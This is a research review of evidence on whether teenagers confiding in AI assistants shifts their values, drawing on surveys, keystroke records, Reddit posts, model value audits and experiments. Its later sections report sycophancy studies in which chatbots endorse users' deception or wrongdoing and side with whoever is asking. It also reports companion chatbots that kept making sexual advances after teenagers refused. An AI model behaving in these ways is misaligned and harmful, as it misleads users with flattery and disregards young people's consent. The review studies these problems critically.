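Surveying the same teenagers more than once can help show whether loneliness or confiding came first, though each could also increase the other. In the best-known follow-up study of adolescents, *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China twice, with an average age of 13. They classed 17% as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24% in the second. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Anxious or depressed adolescents seemed to become dependent partly because they used AI for escape or company.

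This result favours reverse causation, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the adolescents answered before assistants could draw on all of a user's past conversations. A program that remembers those conversations might have different effects. Dependence is also different from confiding. Common Sense Media, for example, counted a child as showing signs of dependence if homework was hard without AI, whether or not the child talked to it about feelings.

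A more recent study, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Its two measures produced different results on how chatbot use and loneliness are related, so it only weakly supports either explanation. Loneliness can mean having nobody to tell a secret to or having too few people to spend time with, and an assistant might relieve one and not the other. The adults may also have had partners and long-standing friends, and a 15-year-old who is still learning to make close friends could respond differently.

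Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and her colleagues have studied middle-school pupils in one state, but they had not published the study when she spoke to NPR in October 2026. She said preliminary data suggest that unhappy children seek out AI and that using it may make them unhappier.

Follow-up studies can still mislead if their measures are imprecise. Suppose two girls both say in the autumn that they are sometimes lonely, but one has been lonely all year and the other has had a bad week. The first girl is more likely to confide in an assistant and more likely to be lonely in the spring. Because the survey recorded the same loneliness for both, the assistant will seem to have made her lonelier.

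Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit the assistant with an improvement that would have happened anyway, because many people seek help at their lowest point. For example, a boy who starts confiding in an assistant the week after a break-up will probably be happier three months later whatever it tells him. Researchers who compared only those two dates might conclude that the assistant had helped.

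### The missing measure of values

None of the six surveys reports a question about values, and the published follow-up studies cover loneliness, mental health and dependence. This research supports the first step in the argument for a minority of teenagers, but it does not test whether an assistant influences their values or whether any influence lasts.

Adding questions about values to a single survey would not show whether confiding in assistants shapes teenagers' values. A girl who already values independence may find it easier to ask a program for advice than to ask her parents. If a survey found that teenagers who confide in assistants value independence more than others do, this could be another case of reverse causation.

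To learn whether confiding in an assistant changes teenagers' values, researchers would need to measure the same teenagers' values before and after they began to confide. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show whether confiding becomes more common but not how any particular child's values change. Panels like the one RAND uses are more promising because researchers can survey the same people again.

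Follow-up studies would also need far more participants than most of these surveys had. Suppose confiding in an assistant every week shifts a value by 0.1 standard deviations, 11% of teenagers confide that often, and their scores on that value at the start and end of the study correlate at 0.5. Researchers would need about 6,000 teenagers to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If only the 5% who would go to a chatbot first were affected, they would need about 12,500. They would have to recruit even more at the start because some teenagers always drop out. Unhappy teenagers, who are the most likely to have an assistant as their primary confidant, may be especially likely to drop out.

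## Conversation records and first-person accounts

Records of what teenagers typed do not depend on their memory or candour, as surveys do. In their own accounts, young people can explain why they confided and how they think it affected them. Most of this evidence, like the surveys, is about whether teenagers confide in assistants. Some accounts also describe influence, but only as the young people perceived it.

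### What children type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux et al., 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The children's parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. About 70% of the children were aged 13 to 17, and most of the others were younger.

The researchers counted in *user-app-days*, each of which is everything one child types into one app on one day. If the girl whose parents dislike her friend writes to ChatGPT on Monday and Tuesday, and also to Character.AI on Tuesday, that counts as three. The study covered 42,355 user-app-days. The median child used AI apps on only four days, and the median user-app-day had six messages.

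A language model, which the researchers had tested against human coders, labelled each user-app-day with every theme that appeared in it, even once. The last column of the table shows the number of user-app-days with a theme divided by the number of children who had at least one such user-app-day.

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of children | Average user-app-days per child with the theme |
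|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| Other role-play | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like talk | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Help with real conversations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |

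A quarter of the children talked to an AI as a friend at least once, and about one in eight sought support for sadness or anxiety. Those who sought such support did so on an average of only about three user-app-days over the nine-month study, so most of them probably did it only occasionally. The surveys suggested that from under a tenth to a fifth of young Americans confide habitually, and these records fit the lower end of that range better.

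They may also miss some confiding. If the girl asks whether she has to obey her parents, the coding scheme could easily class her question as tool use, a category that includes getting an answer to a question. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some children may deal with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. The keyboard also did not record what children said aloud or typed in a web browser.

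The children asked for help with real conversations, such as how to tell a parent about a bad grade, on nearly as many user-app-days as they sought support for sadness or anxiety. This is the rehearsal described earlier. The records do not show whether the children then had these conversations with their parents and friends.

Teenagers aged 16 and 17 used AI as a tool on 80% of user-app-days, compared with about half for children under 12. Violence appeared on 6% to 8% of the older group's user-app-days and on 15% to 24% of the younger group's. Sexual and romantic role-play were also more common among the younger children. However, parents may be more likely to monitor a young child who already takes risks, and older teenagers may be better at avoiding the monitored keyboard.

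Children mostly used companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI for role-play, much of it sexual or violent. They confided more often in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Of the 852 children who talked to an AI as a friend, more than 450 used ChatGPT, as did more than 250 of the 417 who sought support for sadness or anxiety. Children often confided in an app and used it as a tool on the same day. For example, a girl may open ChatGPT for her chemistry homework and end up writing about her friend.

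The study's main weakness for a question about values is that it recorded only the child's side of the conversation. If a girl typed that she was going to ignore her parents, nobody could tell whether the assistant had suggested it. The sample is also unusual, since the parents had paid for monitoring and may be richer or more watchful than most. Children could switch the keyboard off, and may have done so when they had something to hide. Eight users were recorded as one year old, so some of the ages are wrong or belong to shared devices.

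Six of the nine authors work for Aura, and two of them own shares in it. Aura sells monitoring to parents and benefits when they worry, which is a reason to treat the figures for violence and sexual role-play more cautiously than the low figures for emotional support.

### Teenagers' posts about companions

Two studies from September 2026 analysed posts on Reddit, where teenagers describe their use of AI in their own words. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities. They searched for words about attachment, overuse and distress, and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and two researchers sorted the results into 53 topics and seven broader themes.

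Because the posts were found by searching for signs of trouble, they cannot show how common any experience is. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The two researchers interpreted the topics together, so there is no measure of how much they would have agreed if they had worked separately.

Some of the accounts concern identity. One person tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Marcia would have called this exploration. Others noticed that characters they often played were changing how they behaved outside the app, which Namvarpour and colleagues call "identity bleed". One was uncomfortable with how much they were starting to resemble those characters.

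It is the closest thing in these posts to a change in values, but it works differently from an assistant giving one-sided advice, because these users had chosen their characters and written the lines themselves. A girl who plays a defiant daughter every night might become more defiant even if the chatbot never recommends defiance.

The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers the moral, social and academic harms of depending on a companion. Users who wrote about morality were mostly judging their own habit. They feared that other people would think less of them, and one user felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. These users seemed to be applying values they already had, which suggests that they still held those values after a good deal of companion use.

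Some chatbots kept making sexual advances after the user had refused. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that this could teach teenagers that consent is negotiable. But the people who posted about it were complaining, so in Grusec and Goodnow's terms, they had understood the message and rejected it. Teenagers who accepted the message would have had less reason to post.

In these accounts, users mainly describe family as absent. They turned to chatbots when their parents were unavailable, and one described how happy they felt when motherly characters looked after them. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that companions appeal to teenagers who want guidance but also want to depend less on their parents.

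### Parents' and teenagers' accounts compared

Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from two communities for teenagers with 139 from six communities for parents, all written between January 2023 and July 2026. They developed 20 codes for kinds of use, risks, benefits and parents' responses. They checked a language model's coding against human coding of 100 posts, then used the model to code every post.

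| Subject | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI replacing contact with people | 9% | 9% |

Parents wrote most about sexual content, while teenagers wrote most about emotional support. The real difference in their concerns may be smaller, because parents tend to post after a discovery or a crisis, and some of their posts were about young children. The percentages are also rough, because only 139 posts came from parents.

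Parents and teenagers both described AI replacing contact with people. Parents feared that their children would stop confiding in them, and one asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might say no when an AI companion never will. Teenagers also wrote about AI replacing friends and partners, and one told ChatGPT things they no longer told their parents or friends.

Few posts dealt directly with values. Some teenagers had found AI useful for thinking about religion or seeing a relationship from another angle. One came to recognise that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. This was an important change in moral judgement, but it did not necessarily involve a new value, since the teenager may always have believed that sexual assault was wrong. Another teenager believed an AI that predicted they would not reach a goal, because they thought it knew better than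 they did. A parent worried that her daughter, who was still learning what a relationship is, was learning it entirely from a bot.

Sycophancy came up as a risk in 1% of teenagers' posts and 7% of parents' posts. Teenagers may notice it less, or they may like being agreed with.

Of the 1,489 posts by teenagers, 8 mentioned practising social skills as a benefit, whereas 15% of children in the keystroke study had asked for help with a real conversation. Reddit posts probably make displacement look more common, relative to rehearsal, than it is, because a teenager who gets help with an apology has little to write about afterwards, while one who has stopped talking to their friends may want advice.

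### Reasons for choosing AI over people

For Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), researchers talked to 30 Americans aged 14 to 22, some of whom were firmly against using AI for emotional support. Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, wrote it with the Center for Digital Thriving. They deliberately included many LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour. Most of those quoted are young adults, so the reasons may not apply equally to 15-year-olds. They were:

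- They did not want to burden friends or family who had troubles of their own.
- They thought AI would not judge them or use their secrets against them.
- AI replied as though it had been through the same thing.
- It was always available and answered at once.
- It seemed neutral in conflicts with other people.
- Its advice was more detailed and practical than what people gave them.

The last two reasons matter most for values. One young woman asks ChatGPT whether she is in the wrong in a conflict, because the people around her may be biased in her favour. She is asking for a moral judgement from a source she considers impartial. On Grusec and Goodnow's model, a slightly biased assistant might influence her more than a friend whose loyalties she knows.

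A teenage girl said her parents offered quick fixes, such as telling her to go outside, while ChatGPT went into depth. A boy was nervous before a football match, and his father only told him to focus, while AI gave him several ways to calm down. Neither example involves a dispute about values, but teenagers who find an assistant more useful than their parents with nerves may also take it more seriously on other matters.

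Some of the young people recognised the risks. One teenage girl said that AI tries to tell people what they want to hear, and asked why anyone used to that would talk to a person who might disagree. A young adult had become irritated when friends did not reply quickly.

### Lawsuits and case reports

The most serious accounts come from lawsuits and reports of individual cases. In December 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI were both facing wrongful-death suits, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Such cases can show that a harm is possible and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens, because conversations that go well don't lead to lawsuits. They also concern safety more than values, since the main issue is usually whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to respond to danger. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports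 that young people tend to disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and over several sessions. A researcher who reads one conversation at a time could miss these disclosures, and could miss a gradual change in values for the same reason.

### What both sides of the conversation could show

To study how values form, researchers would need many months of both the teenager's messages and the assistant's replies. The available records of minors' conversations are much more limited. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations between teenagers and ChatGPT, Character.AI and other chatbots, averaging about 12 turns. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 conversations from Character.AI. Both projects were about safety.

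Longer records exist for adults. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 adults to obtain their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The histories contained 825,000 exchanges and covered an average of almost two years per person. Over time, people disclosed more personal information and more of them treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one of its suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

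That rise does not show that ChatGPT was changing anyone's values. Accepting an offer to draw up a shopping list might count as following a suggestion, and the share could have risen because ChatGPT made more suggestions. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in about 43% of the exchanges where ChatGPT made one.

With similar records from teenagers, researchers could look at the order in which ideas appear. Suppose the assistant tells the girl in October that a person's friendships are her own business. If she first makes that argument in November, she may have taken it from the assistant, but if she had already made it in September, the assistant was probably agreeing with her. If in January she uses the same argument to defend a cousin who wants to leave the family's church, it has begun to work like a value, because it now guides her in a different situation. She might also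 mention how her mother responded to the argument, which would show that her family had a chance to dispute it.

Researchers have already developed some methods for analysing conversations with chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs, using 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of them from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a scheme for rating whether an assistant's reply supports or resists a distortion of the user's value judgements.

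Even complete records would not be enough to show that the assistant shaped the girl's values, because she might repeat its phrase without believing it or have heard it from a classmate the same week. Researchers would also have to measure her values several times with a questionnaire, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people's values shifted after they talked to chatbots, but the shift had faded by a later test. They would need the same measurements from teenagers who rarely confide in assistants, because those teenagers' values also change at this age.

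Consent would also be difficult, because researchers usually need a parent's permission to study a minor, and a girl who has complained about her parents for months may not want to ask them for it. If she does take part, she may first delete the conversations that matter most. Software on her phone could label the conversations and send researchers only the labels, so neither they nor her parents would have to read what she wrote.

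## What values assistants express in their answers

An assistant can draw teenagers towards an outlook only if its answers favour that outlook. Researchers test for this by asking models survey questions, examining what assistants write to real users, and scoring their advice on invented problems.

### Survey questions put to models

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal freedom and tolerance.

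Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as an average human being, placed its answers on the map using the same formula as for countries, and measured the straight-line distance from the model to each country. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

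Newer and more varied models lean the same way. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten were all on the self-expression side. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an Economist investigation that gave the survey to 25 models. Most were more secular and more in favour of personal freedom than Western countries. xAI's Grok also favoured personal freedom but was more traditional than nearly every country.

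The leaning towards personal freedom is therefore more consistent than the leaning away from religion, and it matters more for the girl whose parents dislike her friend.

Which country a model's answers most resemble depends on the survey. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with six countries, using a workplace-oriented questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores cultures on six dimensions. When the differences on all six were added up, five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. Two older ones, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China than from any other country in the study.

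A single point for each country also hides disagreement within it. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared models with the full range of people's answers to 101 questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. For questions with ordered answers, they measured the average distance between people's answers and the model's, as a fraction of the scale's length.

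Suppose a model answers "strongly agree", while 40% of a country's people strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. Neighbouring answers are a third of the scale apart, so the distance is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.33. If the model had answered "agree", the distance would have been about 0.27. No single answer would give a distance of 0, because people in the country gave different answers.

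### Whether naming a country changes the answers

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested whether models answer differently when told where a user lives. In one version of each question, the user wrote, for instance, "I am from Jordan", and in another, the user asked how someone from Jordan would answer. The table shows how much closer each model's answers came to those of people in the country. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

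| Model | Distance with no country named | Reduction when the user names their country | Reduction when the user asks for a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers came about 2% closer to the views of people in a country when the user named that country, and about 21% closer when the user asked it to predict those views. It can evidently estimate what people in Jordan think, but this has little effect on its own answer when someone from Jordan asks for it. Asking for a prediction helped most on questions about religion.

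Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country has mixed results. In Tao and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of people in each country from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where the model's answers had almost matched people's own. When Luther and Brown told eight models to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in France.

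Models role-playing people of a given nationality also give much more uniform answers than real people do, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). A girl from a liberal family in Jordan could therefore get answers meant for a stereotypical Jordanian.

### How far to trust the questionnaires

Small changes to a questionnaire can greatly alter a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words, and the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that how closely a model matched a culture on some dimensions did not predict how closely it matched that culture on others.

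Nguyen and Ahmad measured this instability for each model and question by adding the variation between repeated runs to the variation between rewordings, then dividing the total by how much the models differed from one another. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that this variation was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one small model 2.4 units across the map, which is also the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

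This is a good reason not to rank the assistants against one another, but it gives less reason to doubt a leaning they share. If every model leaned equally far towards self-expression, the models would hardly differ, so the ratio would be very high even though the leaning was real. The instability also did not cancel out the leaning, because friendly and combative instructions both moved the models, on average, further towards secular and self-expression values.

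A more serious problem is that people confide in assistants through conversation, and Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday conversations. They also asked the models to answer as an average human being, so the answers may reflect what a model treats as normal more than what it would recommend.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models from different countries and developers on everyday scenarios in which each possible action expresses one of Schwartz's ten values. The models had almost identical preferences, with correlations close to 1. If their advice is as similar, a teenager who asks a second assistant for another opinion may get the same one.

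### What Claude expressed in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied what their company's assistant, Claude, wrote to real users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and name the values each reply showed. For example, if a user complained that their role at work didn't suit them and the reply suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Claude recorded users' own values only when users stated them outright.

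The most common values in Claude's replies were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%), transparency (17%), clarity (17%) and thoroughness (14%). These are qualities of good service that strict and permissive families could equally welcome. Huang and colleagues count anything that seems to guide a reply as a value, a much broader definition than a lasting belief about how to live.

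In relationship advice, the values that stood out included "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". "Filial piety", or duty to one's parents, was on the list of 3,307 values but was rare. Talk of healthy boundaries usually assumes that people may limit what others ask of them. Under that assumption, more of a family quarrel counts as what social domain theory calls a personal matter.

Claude supported the user's values in about two-thirds of the conversations where the user expressed any. It offered a different perspective in about 10% and resisted in about 8%. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking". Claude would probably have supported a girl whether she said she valued obedience or independence.

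Huang and colleagues also counted *mirroring*, when both sides of a conversation express the same value. They found it in 20% of supportive conversations but only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. They could not tell whether mirroring was good listening or sycophancy, or which side had raised the value first. The study covered only adult users of older Claude models, and Claude, which identified the values, may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies.

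### Advice about family and faith

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten dilemmas much like the girl's. In one, a student hates the degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, the user's family is planning the user's marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. In a third, an eldest child has to choose between a job abroad and their ageing parents. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced.

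The advice averaged 4.23 when the user wrote in English and named no country, and about 3.7 when the user named one. When users wrote in English, it ranged from an almost balanced 3.05 for users from India to 4.40 for users from Germany. One of the scoring models also rated how far the advice favoured personal autonomy, giving it an average of about 4.6 out of 5.

These scores suggest that naming a country changes advice more than it changes survey answers, which supports the objection that questionnaires predict advice poorly. However, the scoring models were given the user's country, so they may have scored similar replies differently for an Indian and a German. The study also claims that the advice is more individualist than local values, but it seems to have used the wrong survey questions for this comparison. It treats two questions as measures of attitudes to authority and women's careers,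 but Wedgwood and colleagues list both as questions about trust in institutions.

The dilemmas give no ages, but most of them concern adults. An assistant could reasonably tell a 25-year-old to choose her own husband and a 15-year-old to follow her parents' rules. The high autonomy score therefore does not show what an assistant would tell a teenager.

The language of a question can also affect the answer. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when asked in English than in Chinese. A bilingual teenager might therefore get different advice in each language.

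Assistants may show a leaning on religion mostly by leaving it out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) scored answers to everyday ethical questions from 0 to 1 for whether they mentioned religion, and the average was 0.084. Models mentioned religion more in answers about grief and less in answers about personal integrity or the direction of someone's life. According to *FaithfulBench* (2026), models mention religion less often than a representative sample of Americans expected.

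Models also treat religions differently. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked models about converting from one religion to another, then swapped the two religions. The models consistently responded more warmly to some religions than to others. The paper does not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that models express little confidence in religious beliefs when asked for their own view. When they answer as a believer, they stay confident even after an expert admits to having no explanation, whereas real people become less confident. A boy from a devout family who has doubts may therefore hear more scepticism than he would at home if he asks what an assistant thinks, but more certainty than his family feels if he asks it to play a believer.

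### Agreeing with whoever is asking

Much of the research on sycophancy uses posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that eight models approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of the cases where voters had condemned it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

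These figures alone do not show that the models would have sided with any user. Suppose the girl writes that she lied to her parents to see her friend, and the assistant tells her that she did nothing wrong. It may be agreeing with her because she is the user, or because it tends to favour teenagers choosing their own friends. Researchers can test this by describing the same quarrel to the assistant from her mother's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term *moral sycophancy* for cases where a model clears each party when given that party's side.

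Tests may also understate sycophancy, because their wording is often more neutral than what users write. *SyPS* (2026) found that models respond to cues such as distress or a wish for validation, and a teenager writing after a row with her parents could easily give both.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) counted how many turns of pressure it took to change a model's position. Larger models and models that reason before answering held out longer. Training a model to be an assistant made it give way more readily.

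Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. Most of these rates are lower than the one in *ELEPHANT*, perhaps because that figure covers only people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

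Newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic gave them the beginnings of conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and in those about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added training examples to reduce sycophancy, but it cannot say how much of the improvement they caused. It relied on Claude for both the examples and the grading.

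The high rate for spirituality complicates the evidence that assistants lean away from religion. Once a user raises the subject, an assistant's tendency to agree may affect its answer more than that leaning does. It may agree with a boy who is sure of his faith and also with one who has decided to leave it. If a boy asks about a quarrel without mentioning his faith, the answer will probably leave religion out.

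### Why a leaning and sycophancy would do opposite harm

Suppose that half of a group of teenagers come from strict homes and score 2 on a five-point scale of how much they value independence, while the other half score 4. If an assistant always argues for the second half's view and moves each teenager a tenth of the way towards it, the first half rise to 2.2 and the second half stay at 4. The average rises from 3.0 to 3.1, and the gap between the halves shrinks from 2.0 to 1.8 because only the teenagers from strict homes have changed their views.

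A sycophantic assistant might instead move each half 0.1 further towards the side it already favours, to 1.9 and 4.1. The average stays at 3.0, but the gap grows to 2.2. If a girl and her parents each consult the assistant about the same quarrel, they may then find it harder to settle.

Real assistants probably have some leaning of their own and also tend to agree with the user. If an assistant leans towards personal choice, a girl who resents her parents' rule will get strong support, because both tendencies favour her view. A girl who wants to obey will get weaker support, because the assistant's leaning goes against her view. Teenagers who already value independence would then grow more convinced of their views than the others would, and the average value teenagers place on independence would also rise.

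### Tests with teenage users

No known audit scores the values in assistants' advice to teenagers about family disputes, religious doubt or duty to parents. Existing tests with teenage users check for safety problems. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, and looked for failures in how the chatbots handled mental health. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) graded replies to the same age group for sexual content, drugs and violence.

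Simulated teenagers are not always convincing either. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) includes an example based on a request for help with fractions. The simulated 15- to 17-year-old replies as though someone else had asked, and suggests talking about climate change instead.

Two other projects come closer to the subject. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of assistance in East and Southeast Asia, covers interfaith romance and duties to parents, but it is not specifically about teenagers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) has scoring rules for individual countries, including one that marks down replies that coach children under 12 in China to defy their parents. Many families would dispute such a rule for a 17-year-old, so an audit of advice to teenagers might do better to report whether replies favor obeying or defying parents, without marking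 them right or wrong.

Such an audit could use one quarrel, such as the one over the girl's friend, and change only what she wants. If the replies scored 4.4 for individualism when she wanted to defy her parents and 2.8 when she wanted to obey them, the average of 3.6 would indicate a leaning towards individualism, and the gap of 1.6 would measure how far the assistant follows the user. Some of that gap would be reasonable, because good advice depends partly on what a person wants. Researchers could repeat the test with users aged 13, 17 and 25, and with families of different religions. They would need to hide these details from whoever scores the replies. They would also need to run some of the conversations in the ordinary app, because companies may tune it to be warmer than the version most researchers test.

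## Controlled experiments on trust and moral judgement

When researchers assign advice at random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the advice. Surveys and conversation records cannot show whether advice caused a difference, because teenagers choose for themselves whether to confide. Most of the experiments test whether a listener gains influence over the person confiding, and very few check whether that influence lasts. Most participants were adults. Two experiments involved teenagers, but they measured what the teenagers thought of an assistant's replies, not whether the replies changed their minds.

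### How teenagers rate a friendly assistant

For *I am here for you*, the psychologists Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang recruited 284 American parents online, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Parents and children read two short conversations between an AI and a pupil whose group had ignored the pupil's ideas for a project. In one, written in a relational style, the AI said that it cared, was proud of the pupil and would always be there to listen. In the other, which the researchers call transparent, it pointed out that AI has no feelings and described what many students go through. The conversations were almost equally long, and both ended with the pupil planning to speak to the group the next day.

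Of the children who had a view, 67% preferred the relational style, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. The share preferring the relational style falls to about 60% if the 31 children who wanted to chat with neither or were unsure are included. Parents were more cautious, but 53% of those with a view preferred the relational style for their child, and 29% preferred the transparent one.

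The children also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The chatbot's style affected closeness most and trust least. The friendlier style probably also made similar advice seem more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was larger than the one in trust, and with about 280 children, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.41. Kim and colleagues conclude instead that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in their analysis, which could adjust for characteristics such as age.

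Children who preferred the relational style had weaker family relationships, which their parents rated at 46.6 on average, compared with 51.9 for children who preferred the transparent style. The scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child who preferred the transparent style would score higher than one who preferred the relational style about 65% of the time. Children who preferred the relational style also reported more anxiety and stress. Their friendships were weaker than those of children who liked both styles, but not reliably weaker than those of children who preferred the transparent style.

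The researchers could assign conversations at random but not families, so this part of the study shows only a correlation. It suggests that an assistant that writes as a friend appeals most to children who have fewer people to contradict it. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to speak up, but the researchers did not measure whether one style made the children more willing to follow that advice, so the study does not show whether the friend-like style would also influence these children more.

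### Dating advice from parents and models

*An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* came closer to measuring influence. Its 404 participants, aged 13 to 17, read about three dating conflicts taken from an advice app. For each conflict, they read advice from a parent, from ChatGPT or Gemini, or from AskElle, a model trained to give relationship advice. They rated how well the advice would help them cope, how likely they were to act on it, and how much they trusted it.

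The models' advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents' on these measures. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model's advice would score higher than a parent's about 58% of the time. This advantage is modest, and the design may have favoured the models because the conflicts were not from the participants' own lives. Parents could not draw on what they knew about their own children, such as how a daughter's last relationship ended, which might have improved their advice.

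The wording of the advice helps explain the ratings. Parents tended to dismiss the problems as temporary or superficial. ChatGPT and Gemini were too accommodating and sometimes reinforced a teenager's most extreme reading of events. The best-rated answers accepted the teenager's feelings but questioned their interpretation, then suggested what to do and even say. This fits Grusec and Goodnow's model, in which a young person is more likely to accept a message that seems appropriate. It also suggests teenagers do not simply prefer whoever agrees with them.

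The teenagers' preferences changed as they read more advice. ChatGPT and Gemini did best when their advice came first. AskElle, an app created by Elle Liemandt, did best when its advice came third, and the teenagers strongly preferred it once they could compare all three sources. Because these preferences can reverse within three pieces of advice, they are a poor guide to which source a teenager will trust after a year.

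What people want from an adviser also depends on its role. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 undergraduates wanted a coach-like assistant to provide structure and focus on goals, and a friend-like one to offer warmth and humour. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment read about a pupil with hurt feelings, but they might prefer a plainer manner if they were asking whether to change school.

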